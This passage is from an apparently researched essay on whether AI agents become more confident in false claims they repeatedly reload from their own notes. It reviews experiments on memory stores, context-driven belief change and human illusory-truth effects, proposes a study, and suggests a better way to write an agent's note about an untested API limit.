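With a constant gain, the agent's confidence rises from 80 per cent to about 99 per cent. With a diminishing gain, it levels off near 88 per cent, and most of the rise comes from the first two restatements. The diminishing gain seems more realistic, because wrong answers in Fastowski and Kasneci's experiment also rose mostly with the first two copies of a falsehood. If so, preventing later restatements would help little once the agent had made the first few.

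The rate of one restatement every 20 windows is also an assumption. An agent that sees a claim in more places might restate it more often. If every copy produced another copy every 20 windows, one copy would become 1,024 after 200 windows. The size of the window would stop this growth, and many systems load only a few entries anyway. Wang and colleagues' agents, for example, normally retrieved five past attempts for each task. If all five repeated the same claim, there would be no room for an entry that contradicted it.

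### Why some stores fill with falsehoods

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, studied what happens when a model's answers become its own future reading. The model answered questions using records drawn at random from a store, and each answer went back into the store as a new record. The software never deleted anything. If *f* is the share of false records, *n* is the number of records and *G(f)* is the probability that the next one is false, then each new record changes the false share by about

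$$\Delta f \approx \frac{G(f) - f}{n}$$

The share of false records in the store rises if the model's new records are false more often than the existing ones, and falls if they are false less often. For example, if half the existing records are false, the share rises when 60 per cent of new records are false and falls when 40 per cent are.

Chen and colleagues found that models were more likely to copy a falsehood when they had retrieved more false records. Most stores ended up either mostly false or mostly accurate. Of 220 runs that started with 90 per cent of their records false, only 3.6 per cent ended between these outcomes, compared with 20.6 per cent if the results had been evenly spread. When the researchers simulated a reader that ignored how many of its records were false, 113 of 300 runs (38 per cent) ended in that range. The models' sensitivity to the number of false records therefore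 seems to have caused the split.

The same starting share could lead to either outcome, usually depending on the first few new records. A more capable model didn't solve the problem. In tests of frontier-scale models, 85 per cent of stores ended mostly false, although Chen and colleagues had predicted fewer than half.

Existing knowledge gave some protection. When every retrieved record was false, models copied the falsehood 71 per cent of the time for the third of facts they knew least well, and 41 per cent for the third they knew best. An agent would have no such protection if its note gave the wrong batch limit for one company's API, because it wouldn't already know the right one.

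This is the best evidence that an agent's own writing can strengthen a false claim over time, and the cause appears to be the number of copies the model reads. Chen and colleagues didn't compare a model's own records with records attributed to someone else, so authorship might also contribute. Their results also depend on how the software chooses records. Ranking records by similarity to the question, instead of drawing them at random, changed the share of runs that ended mostly false by 50 percentage points. And the models received no feedback from outside the store, whereas an agent that calls a real API sometimes gets a result that conflicts with its notes.

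### When a guess becomes a fact

An agent can state a claim more strongly without adding another copy of it. Suppose its first note was "One batch of 140 rows timed out, so there may be a size limit." If the agent later replaces this with "The export API rejects batches over 100 rows", the file still has one copy of the claim, but nothing in the next context window shows that the claim began as a guess.

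*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined a similar change in two personal assistants with long-term memory. When the assistants stored proposals that users had never acknowledged, they recorded between 86 and 100 per cent of them as confirmed information or facts about the user. A proposal to a user differs from a guess about an API, but in both cases the agent loses the information it would need to judge the claim later. If agents treat their own guesses the same way, their confidence could jump when they rewrite a note. But it wouldn't keep rising for this reason, because an agent can remove a qualification only once.

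Some agents rewrite their whole memory after each stretch of work instead of adding to it. *KEEPER* (2026) uses the term "self-consistency bias" for the survival of false claims through repeated rewrites. A claim could survive 200 rewrites while the memory never contained more than one copy of it. Its survival would show that the agent had failed to correct it, but it would not show that repetition had made the agent more confident.

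### Why the agent doesn't test the limit

The note about the 100-row limit also affects what the agent can learn. Small batches can't show whether the limit is real, but a batch of 150 rows could. Suppose such a batch succeeds 1 per cent of the time if there is a limit and 95 per cent of the time if there isn't. If the odds in favour of the limit start at 4:1, then after one success they become

$$\frac{4}{1} \times \frac{0.01}{0.95} \approx 0.042$$

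This is a probability of about 4 per cent. One call could almost settle the question, and if the limit were real, the agent would lose only the time it took to resend the rows in smaller batches. But an agent that trusts its note has no reason to make the call, and it might even take 200 successful exports as proof that the limit is real.

A false note can also lead an agent to misinterpret its failures. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) describes a "self-confirmation trap", in which an agent makes a mistake and then stores a lesson that justifies it. In its example, a task's rules forbid paying for reservation changes with travel certificates. The agent tries to use one anyway, and the system rejects it. The agent decides that it did the steps in the wrong order and stores advice to reorder them and try again.

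The exporting agent could make a similar mistake. If a batch of 90 rows timed out on a busy morning, it might lower the supposed limit to 80 instead of checking whether batch size caused the timeouts. Each later timeout could lower the limit further, and the agent would have no reason to raise it because it would never send a larger batch.

Avoiding the test explains why the agent keeps its false belief, but not why its confidence would rise. But the two problems can reinforce each other. If restatements raise the agent's confidence from 80 to 99 per cent, it has even less reason to risk a failed export, and it can write more of them while the belief goes untested.

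### Training a model on its own transcripts

The effect of reloading the note could accumulate if developers trained a later model on the agent's transcripts. The 200 windows that each contained one copy of the note would become 200 training examples. Training on them could have a lasting effect on the model's weights, somewhat as repeated reading has a lasting effect on people.

Training only on transcripts of successful work would not filter out this habit, because all 200 exports succeeded. If developers also trained only on the text the agent produced, leaving out the notes that the software loaded, the model would still learn from plans that mention the limit and from hundreds of calls with small batches. It could then go on splitting exports after someone had deleted the note.

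There is little evidence about how strong this effect would be. *Layer of Truth* found that training on repeated falsehoods moved probability towards incorrect answers, but the training texts were not an agent's transcripts. In *S3Gym* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a set of games that tests whether models can improve from their own experience, training on a model's own attempts gave unstable results, but those results concern performance in games, not belief in false claims.

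### How reading changes a model's opinions

Text does accumulate within a single window as an agent works, and this can change a model's answers even when nobody repeats a claim. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. They asked models 51 political survey questions on subjects such as gun control and single-use plastics. The models then either read long texts by or about political figures or researched the survey topics using a web-search agent, and answered the same questions again.

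The researchers also measured behaviour by giving the models tasks in which each available action implied a political position. The table shows how often answers and actions changed.

| Model | Stated belief after reading | Stated belief after research | Behaviour after reading | Behaviour after research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 1.7% | 10.1% | 9.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 18.4% | 10.6% | 17.8% | 14.9% |
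| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 9.5% | 25.6% | 23.6% |
| Grok 4 | 27.2% | 10.8% | 23.3% | 24.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7% | 5.3% | 15.6% | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.2% | 10.1% | 9.1% | 8.1% |

In every model, reading changed stated beliefs more than research did. Geng and colleagues suggest this is because the research agent collected short excerpts and summaries, while the reading task put up to 80,000 words in the context window. After reading, stated beliefs tended to move towards the politics of the source, so random changes between answers are unlikely to explain the whole effect.

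The researchers also varied the reading length from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens. With two conservative texts, longer reading generally produced larger changes. With two progressive texts, any change usually came early, and further reading added little even though it contained new material.

To find out which parts of the texts mattered, Geng and colleagues hid the sentences most closely related to each question. In some cases this made little difference. With conservative texts, Grok 4 still changed between 83 and 90 per cent of its answers on a smaller set of questions, whether they hid 10 sentences or 200. They conclude that the overall framing of a text influenced the models more than specific information on the topic. But their method found sentences by similarity of wording and meaning, so it may have missed arguments that were only indirectly related to a question.

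These results aren't an illusory truth effect, because the models read new arguments instead of repeated copies of one claim. Some of the changes may have been reasonable responses to those arguments. Authorship doesn't explain the results either, since the models' stated beliefs changed less in the research condition, where the accumulated text included their own notes, than after they read other people's texts. The results show that the presence of related text can be enough to change a model's answers.

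The study is a reason to watch for changes in the exporting agent within a long window. A day's logs and plans might make the agent more inclined to accept the limit by evening than it was in the morning. The next window would start without that day's text, except what the agent had saved. Geng and colleagues measured the changes immediately and didn't test how long they lasted.

### False notes in a 30-hour run

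Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, placed 13 agents, all running Claude Opus 4.7, on a simulated island with blocks to stack and hills to climb, and gave them no task. Every hour for 30 hours, the software cleared the context window and restored the island to its original state. It then loaded each agent's file of knowledge and techniques in full, along with a one-line summary of each entry in its event log. An agent could therefore read a note from the first hour in each of the next 29 windows.

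The notes were generally useful. When the researchers later gave the agents specific goals, those with 30 hours of notes placed an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for agents that started without notes. But in a contest to build the tallest tower, two of the agents with notes managed only four blocks, fewer than any of the agents without notes.

Agent 7, one of the weakest builders, had a false belief in its notes. It believed that the command for placing a block didn't stack blocks reliably, so it should throw them into position instead. Cloos and colleagues erased every mention of this belief, then ran the agent five times with the edited notes and five times with the originals. It built significantly taller towers with the edited notes.

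This is strong evidence that the note caused the poor performance, at least in this agent. It doesn't show that repetition or authorship increased the note's effect, because the researchers removed all the mentions at once and did not try a different label. Having the claim in the context window is enough to explain the result. The belief may have lasted because an agent that throws its blocks has few chances to learn that placing them works.

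Two other agents corrected false notes after an action gave an unexpected result. Agent 9 had recorded as fact that a rock on the island could not be placed. It later tried again at a greater height and succeeded. Agent 10 recorded that it had juggled two blocks for ten cycles and called its method "bulletproof". When it tried 50 cycles, all 50 took 2.4 seconds, less than the time a single throw needed to go up and come down (about 2.6 seconds). The agent realised that its program had been catching each block almost as soon as it let go, and rewrote the technique in its notes.

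Agent 10 made its correction within the same hour, so the case provides little evidence about the effect of repeated reloads. But the experiment's rules did not allow agents to delete entries from the event log, so later windows loaded summaries of both the false record and the correction. The correction may not completely remove the false record's influence. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) found that an outdated memory about a user could still affect an assistant's answer even when the assistant recognised the newer one.

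The island agents had instructions to mark uncertain claims and rewrite disproved ones immediately, but they rarely deleted anything, and their files grew at a roughly steady rate. Copies of a claim could therefore build up, though Cloos and colleagues didn't count how often each agent restated the same belief.

### Does keeping old rules make an agent worse?

Wang and colleagues compared agents that saved their lessons for later tasks with agents that discarded them after use. Both kinds kept records of their past attempts and could turn them into lessons, such as rules or advice, for the current task. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks, and the researchers tested it on new tasks after each round.

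The tasks came from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table shows the percentage of new tasks that the agents completed.

| Model | Tasks | Guidance discarded | Guidance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout | WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

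Keeping the guidance lowered performance in all four comparisons, by up to 28 percentage points. Wang and colleagues suggest that one cause is "error reproduction", in which a faulty rule leads the agent to act wrongly and the record of that action later leads it to write the same rule again. This could happen even after someone deleted the original rule. In the export example, an agent without its note might see months of small batches in its logs and conclude that the API has a limit.

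To look for this process, Wang and colleagues flagged a rule if agents' success rate was at least 5 percentage points lower on tasks where the software had loaded the rule than on tasks where it hadn't. In most of the six settings, a new rule was more likely to be flagged if it came from attempts made with a flagged rule in the context window. The largest difference was 55 percentage points. But the software may have loaded certain rules for harder tasks, and the researchers say that the association doesn't establish a cause.

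There is also a simpler explanation for the harm. A rule that worked in one task may be wrong for another, and loading it once would be enough to mislead the agent. The experiment shows that the stored guidance did damage on average, but it doesn't separate the effect of the number of copies from the effect of the rules' content, and it doesn't test whether authorship matters.

Other recent studies also suggest that a bad memory can cause harm just by being present. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) tested agents on 231 long tasks with memories that conflicted with what they needed to do. The harm was about the same whether the memory was in the system prompt or at the bottom of each observation. The harm appeared only in tasks with enough steps, which suggests that it spread from one action to the next within a task.

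*Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) describes an agent whose memory had linked the word "Tuesday" with doubling a number. When a new problem mentioned Tuesday, the agent doubled the result and answered 122, even though it had recognised that the correct answer was 61. In another example, the agent was more confident in its wrong answers than in its correct ones. A false memory can therefore produce high confidence without hundreds of reloads, so if an agent is very sure of an old note, its developer can't assume that its confidence has grown.

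### An experiment to separate the causes

To find out why an agent trusts a note, researchers could write claims about imaginary software, which no model could have learned about in training. Half the claims would be true in a simulated system and half false. For each claim, the researchers would measure the probability the agent assigns to its answer and the confidence it states. They would also record whether the agent tested the claim, for example by sending a batch of 150 rows, when a test could save it work.

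The first part of the experiment would control exactly what appeared in the test window:

| What changes | Versions |
|---|---|
| Earlier reloads of the unchanged note | 0, 20 or 200 |
| Copies in the test window | 1, 2, 4 or 11 |
| Stated author | The agent, a named colleague or nobody |
| Wording | A firm claim, or a guess based on one failed call |

This gives 72 combinations. Unrelated notes would pad all the windows to the same length. When a window contained several copies of the claim from a colleague, the label would name the same colleague each time, because agreement between different people could be real evidence. A further set of windows would leave out the claim, to show how much a single copy adds.

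A simple model for the results would be

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\log_2 C + c\,A + d\,H + e\,R$$

Here *p* is the answer probability, *C* is the number of copies and *R* is the number of earlier reloads. *A* is 1 if the note is labeled as the agent's own and 0 if it is labeled as the colleague's, and *H* is 1 if the note is worded as a guess and 0 if it is worded firmly. The windows without a label would need a separate term. A positive *b* would mean that copies increase confidence, and a positive *c* would mean that the agent trusts its own notes more than a colleague's. A negative *d* would mean that the agent takes the doubt in the wording into account. The researchers should also test whether these effects combine, since extra copies might matter more when the agent appears to have written them all.

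For a model with fixed weights and identical test windows, *e* should be zero. Testing this is still worthwhile as a check on the rest of the system. If confidence rises with the number of reloads, the researchers should look for a change in the model, or for software that added something from earlier windows.

The second part would let agents manage their own notes for 200 windows. In half the runs, an occasional task would require a batch of more than 100 rows, so the agent would have to test the limit. The researchers would save the notes file after windows 1, 20, 100 and 200 and load each version into a fresh window with the same question. Any steady rise in confidence would then have to come from the contents of the file.

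They could find the cause by editing the file from window 200, much as Cloos and colleagues did with Agent 7, but making one change at a time. One version would keep only a single copy of the claim, another would restore the original doubt, and a third would change the stated author. If confidence stayed high after all three changes, they would next remove the log of 200 successful exports, which the agent might be treating as evidence for a limit it had never tested.

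## What weakens the effect of repetition?

Repetition affects people less if they judge whether a statement is true when they first read it, or if someone warns them beforehand that some statements are false. Labelling a statement as false also works, but only while people remember the label. An agent doesn't need to remember the label if it stays in the note, because the software loads the label and the statement together every time. There is much less direct evidence about how to write notes for an agent, and several sensible measures are supported only by reasoning.

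### Judging a statement on first reading

The meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues found a much smaller effect in studies where participants judged truth during the exposure phase. In *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth* (2020), Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh tested whether this protection depends on what people know. Students rated 100 statements for either interest or truth, then rated the truth of those statements and 100 new ones on a six-point scale. Multiple-choice questions at the end showed which relevant facts each student knew. The table gives the average truth ratings of false statements in two of the experiments, which had 68 and 89 participants.

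| Time before test | Task at first reading | Known, new | Known, repeated | Unknown, new | Unknown, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Rate interest | 2.66 | 2.95 | 3.93 | 4.07 |
| None | Rate truth | 2.44 | 2.32 | 3.87 | 4.02 |
| Two days | Rate interest | 2.67 | 2.87 | 3.96 | 4.10 |
| Two days | Rate truth | 2.61 | 2.52 | 3.91 | 4.08 |

Judging truth first removed the effect for falsehoods that contradicted something the students knew, and the effect was still absent two days later. Judging first made no difference for the other falsehoods. Brashier and colleagues suggest that judging a statement prompts people to search their memory for the relevant fact, which helps only if they know it.

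The knowledge questions came last, so the false statements could have affected the answers. But two other experiments, which estimated knowledge from norms, also found that repetition had no effect for well-known facts when participants had first judged whether the statements were true.

Judging whether claims are true while reading them can prevent the effect, even when people have no relevant facts to remember. In *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* (Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues, 2025), participants saw 60 claims about products with invented brand names. The 527 participants who only read the claims later rated them truer than new ones. In a separate experiment, 519 participants judged the truth of the claims as they read them, and later rated them no truer than new ones.

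Bell and colleagues suggest that people sometimes remember their earlier verdict and reuse it. This would explain why the effect was absent after ten minutes but present after a week in Nadarevic and Erdfelder's earlier experiment. It doesn't explain why judging unknown facts failed to help the students in the 2020 study, who could presumably have remembered their verdicts too. Those students had more statements to remember, but nobody has shown that this accounts for the difference.

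Calvillo and Smelter (2020) also found, in *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, that the effect was smaller when people judged the accuracy of news headlines on first reading. Paying people to be accurate seems to do less. Nieman Lab's *Paying people to be more mindful of the truth* (2021) describes experiments in which a $1 bonus made no difference, even with repeated reminders. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) cite other work in which the effect persisted despite both payment and advice from a reliable source.

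These results don't transfer directly to an agent. A model with fixed weights doesn't retain its verdict on a claim from an earlier context window, so the agent has to write the verdict in the note. The model also has no background knowledge of one company's API, so the agent needs to check whether the 100-row limit exists, because more reasoning won't help much.

### Warnings before and after reading

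A warning that some statements are false can roughly halve the effect if people get it before reading them. *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True* (Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman, 2020) reports three experiments in which people read 36 trivia statements and later rated those statements and 36 new ones. Before reading, some participants learned that half of the statements (or, in one version, "some" of them) were false. Others received this warning only before the rating task, or not at all. The table shows how often people rated statements on the "true" side of the scale.

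| Experiment | Time before test | Warning | New (%) | Repeated (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (220 people) | 3–6 days | None | 51.2 | 70.1 | 18.9 |
| First | 3–6 days | Before reading | 51.3 | 60.2 | 8.9 |
| Second (282 people) | 20 minutes | None | 47.9 | 78.5 | 30.6 |
| Second | 20 minutes | Before test only | 45.9 | 80.4 | 34.5 |
| Second | 20 minutes | Before reading and test | 52.9 | 65.1 | 12.2 |
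| Third (404 people) | 20 minutes | Before test only | 48.9 | 75.9 | 27.0 |
| Third | 20 minutes | Before reading and test | 50.3 | 61.0 | 10.7 |

A warning given only before the test had no detectable benefit. Jalbert and colleagues had expected this, partly because people may already have accepted the statements as true while reading them, and partly because asking for a truth rating itself implies that some statements are false.

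Early warnings reduced belief in repeated statements generally, including the true ones, and did not make people better at telling true statements from false ones. This was still an improvement, because half of the statements were false and people had been accepting too many of the repeated ones. But if an agent's notes are mostly accurate, a similar warning might make it doubt notes it should trust.

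Jalbert and colleagues found that an early warning weakened the effect of repetition. Warnings made no reliable difference in the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues, but the results from Jalbert and colleagues are better evidence because they assigned participants to the different warnings at random.

A late warning can help if it explains the effect in detail. Nadarevic and Aßfalg (2016), in *Unveiling the truth*, told participants about the illusory truth effect and asked them to avoid it. This made no significant difference in their first experiment. In the second, they added reminders and comprehension questions, and the effect shrank but did not disappear. Udry and Barber (2024), in *The illusory truth effect*, also list awareness of the effect among the interventions that reduce it.

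In the doctoral thesis *Untersuchungen zur zeitlichen Stabilität und zur Vermeidbarkeit der Wahrheitsillusion*, Calio (2019) tested a similar warning on 167 people and offered €30 prizes for accuracy. The effect was 0.57 standard deviations without the warning and 0.27 with it. Calio analysed the answers with a version of the fluency-first model. The warning lowered the estimated probability that people relied on fluency, but it did not significantly change their use of knowledge or their guessing.

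The reduction was largest for false statements that were easy to check against general knowledge. There was hardly any reduction for difficult false statements, although Calio describes this difference without reporting a test of it. As with judging truth at first reading, the warning may have helped least when people had no relevant knowledge to rely on.

### Labels that people forget

In 1996, Brown and Nix told participants whether each statement was true or false when they first read it. As Calio describes the results, participants tested a week later rated repeated false statements as less true than new ones, while those tested after a month rated the repeated ones as truer. Those tested after a month had apparently forgotten the labels but still found the statements familiar.

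A made-up example shows how one exposure can lower belief at first and raise it later. Suppose that remembering a "false" label lowers a rating by 1 point, while familiarity without the label raises it by 0.4. If *m* is the proportion of people who remember the label, the average change is

$$0.4(1-m) - m$$

When 60 per cent remember the label, the average falls by 0.44 points. When only 20 per cent remember it, the average rises by 0.12. The change switches from negative to positive when *m* drops below about 29 per cent, even if the boost from familiarity stays the same.

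Calio cites a 2005 study by Skurnik and colleagues as further evidence that labels protect people only for a while, and a 2017 study by Swire and colleagues for comparison.

Labels that describe the source instead of the statement can also fail quickly. Begg, Anas and Farinacci used this kind of label in 1992 when they told listeners that one speaker's statements were all false. Bell and colleagues put a bright red "Advertising" label on some product claims and a blue "Study" label on others. When people had only read the claims, the labels made no significant difference to truth ratings about a minute later. When people had judged the claims at first reading, they later rated the advertising claims lower, but the difference was tiny. Changing the share of advertising from 20 to 60 per cent had no significant effect in either experiment.

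If an agent's note includes the label "not tested", the label appears unchanged in the context window every time the note is reloaded. The model might give the label too little weight, but unlike a person, it can't forget the label and remember only the claim. The label can still disappear if the agent copies the claim into a log without it, or if the software loads only part of the note.

### Does reasoning help a model weigh evidence?

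A label helps only if the model takes it into account, and reasoning in writing before answering might make that more likely. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning makes models combine evidence more consistently. They gave models results from related experiments and asked how likely a biological hypothesis was to be true, such as that a drug lowers the activity of a particular gene in a line of cancer cells.

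They measured the weight that a model gave to a result by how much it changed the odds:

$$w = 10\log_{10}\frac{p_{\text{after}}/(1-p_{\text{after}})}{p_{\text{before}}/(1-p_{\text{before}})}$$

Here *p* is the model's stated probability, and weight is measured in decibans. For example, a move from 50 to 80 per cent is a weight of about 6 decibans.

One test put the same strong result first, fourth, seventh or tenth among ten results. The other nine were uninformative and stayed in the same order, so the strong result's position should not have mattered. Another test gave the model a supporting result, an artificial opposing result of equal size, and then both together. Igoe and colleagues expected the pair's weight to equal the sum of the two separate weights. The table shows how far the models departed from these standards, where zero is ideal. Ibis0 is a version of Qwen3 that the researchers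 trained to give accurate probabilities.

| Model | Written reasoning | Extra weight when first (decibans) | Error in combining results (decibans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | No | +0.69 | 7.54 |
| Qwen3-30B | Yes | +0.20 | 2.87 |
| Ibis0 | No | +0.18 | 0.94 |
| Ibis0 | Yes | −0.27 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | −0.03 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Yes | −0.27 | 1.55 |

Reasoning made the original Qwen3 model more consistent on both tests, but the improvement in combining results was more important. The error there fell from 7.54 decibans, which multiplies or divides the odds by 5.7, to 2.87, which does so by 1.9. The effect of position was small even without reasoning, at 0.69 decibans, or about the difference between probabilities of 50 and 54 per cent.

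Reasoning did not clearly help Ibis0. It reduced the extra weight on the first result by about as much as it had in Qwen3, but this took the model past zero to a slightly larger bias in the other direction. The error in combining results stayed almost the same. Training had already reduced that error to less than 1 deciban without any reasoning. During training, the model received a score of

$$1-(p-\theta)^2$$

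where *θ* was 1 if the experiment supported the hypothesis and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80 per cent therefore earned 0.96 if the hypothesis was supported and 0.36 if it wasn't, so the model did best on average by stating probabilities that matched how often hypotheses turned out to be supported.

Adding the weights is also strictly correct only if the two results are independent once we know whether the hypothesis is true. Two closely related experiments could plausibly share a source of error, so some of the departure from zero might be reasonable, but this is unlikely to explain an error as large as 7.54 decibans.

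Igoe and colleagues did not test repeated claims, the model's own earlier statements or an agent's notes. They also compared answers with and without reasoning in only one family of models, because GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 always reasoned. The study gives some reason to hope that reasoning would help a model weigh its note against conflicting documentation, but it doesn't show that a reasoning model would recognise three copies of the note as one piece of evidence.

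### Rewriting the note about the export API

The agent's original note was "The export API rejects batches over 100 rows." A more useful version might be:

> 3 March, 09:10: One export of 140 rows timed out, and the error message did not mention batch size. The API may have a size limit below 140 rows, but this is untested, and the server may also have been busy. For now, send 100 rows or fewer, but don't treat successful small batches as evidence of a limit. On 2 April, send 140 rows at a quiet hour and replace this note with the result. In plans and logs, refer to this note instead of copying the claim.

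The new note begins with what happened, so a later reader can see that the claim rests on one timeout. The experiment by Wang and colleagues supports writing notes this way only indirectly, because it tested what happens when agents discard their stored rules. The case for adding an observation to a conclusion rests on reasoning, since an agent can't judge the strength of evidence that the note leaves out.

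The words "not tested" preserve the agent's original doubt. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* showed that assistants easily lose such qualifications when they store information. Asking an agent to keep them may not be enough. The agents on the simulated island were told to mark uncertain claims, yet one still recorded as fact that a rock could not be placed. Software could refuse to save any note that lacks a status, such as "tested" or "not tested".

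The doubt would probably also make an agent less confident and more willing to test the claim, but this is an inference. Nikeghbal and colleagues showed experimentally that a one-sentence label can change a model's answers, but their label attributed an argument to the model and expressed no doubt about it.

If only the doubtful notes are marked, an agent might assume that the unmarked ones have passed a test. Brashier and colleagues cite a study in which marking some fake news stories as false made unmarked stories seem more accurate. Giving every note a status would avoid this, though the comparison between news readers and agents is only an analogy.

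The evidence for removing duplicates is better. Experiments by Schuster and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues show that extra copies do harm, although neither team tested removing duplicates from an agent's notes.

Such a system would have to avoid deleting real evidence. Two entries might both mention a 100-row limit because the agent copied one from the other, or because two separate exports failed. If each entry recorded the date and time of the failure, software could merge entries that describe the same call and list different calls under a single claim. This suggestion also rests on reasoning, but it follows from the earlier calculation with Bayes' theorem, in which a second report counts only if it adds information.

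A date for the next check gives the agent a reason to do what it would otherwise avoid. Suppose the false limit costs one extra call a day. As before, assume a 20 per cent chance that there is no limit, in which case a batch of 140 rows has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding. Over the next 30 days, the test would save an average of

$$0.20 \times 0.95 \times 30 = 5.7 \text{ calls}$$

There is an 80 per cent chance that the limit is real and the test wastes one call, so the expected waste is only about 0.8 of a call. A test would be harder to justify if a failure could delete data or charge a customer. In that case, the agent should look for the limit in the documentation or ask a person.

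The evidence for scheduled checks is also indirect. The corrections by two of the island agents show that contact with the world can lead an agent to fix a note. But no schedule prompted these corrections, so they don't show how often an agent should check its notes or whether it would record the result correctly.

The agent should keep the result of a successful test instead of just deleting the old note, because it might otherwise infer the same limit again from its logs. A note such as "On 2 April, a batch of 140 rows succeeded" would contradict that inference.

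A failed test needs more care. Suppose such failures happen 5 per cent of the time without a limit and 99 per cent of the time with one. If the agent records only that the batch failed, the odds of a limit rise from 4:1 to about 79:1. The agent would then be almost certain of a limit, even if the server had only been busy both times. It therefore needs the error message. A message that gives a maximum batch size would confirm the limit. After another timeout, the agent should leave the claim marked as untested until it can try again or find the limit in the documentation.
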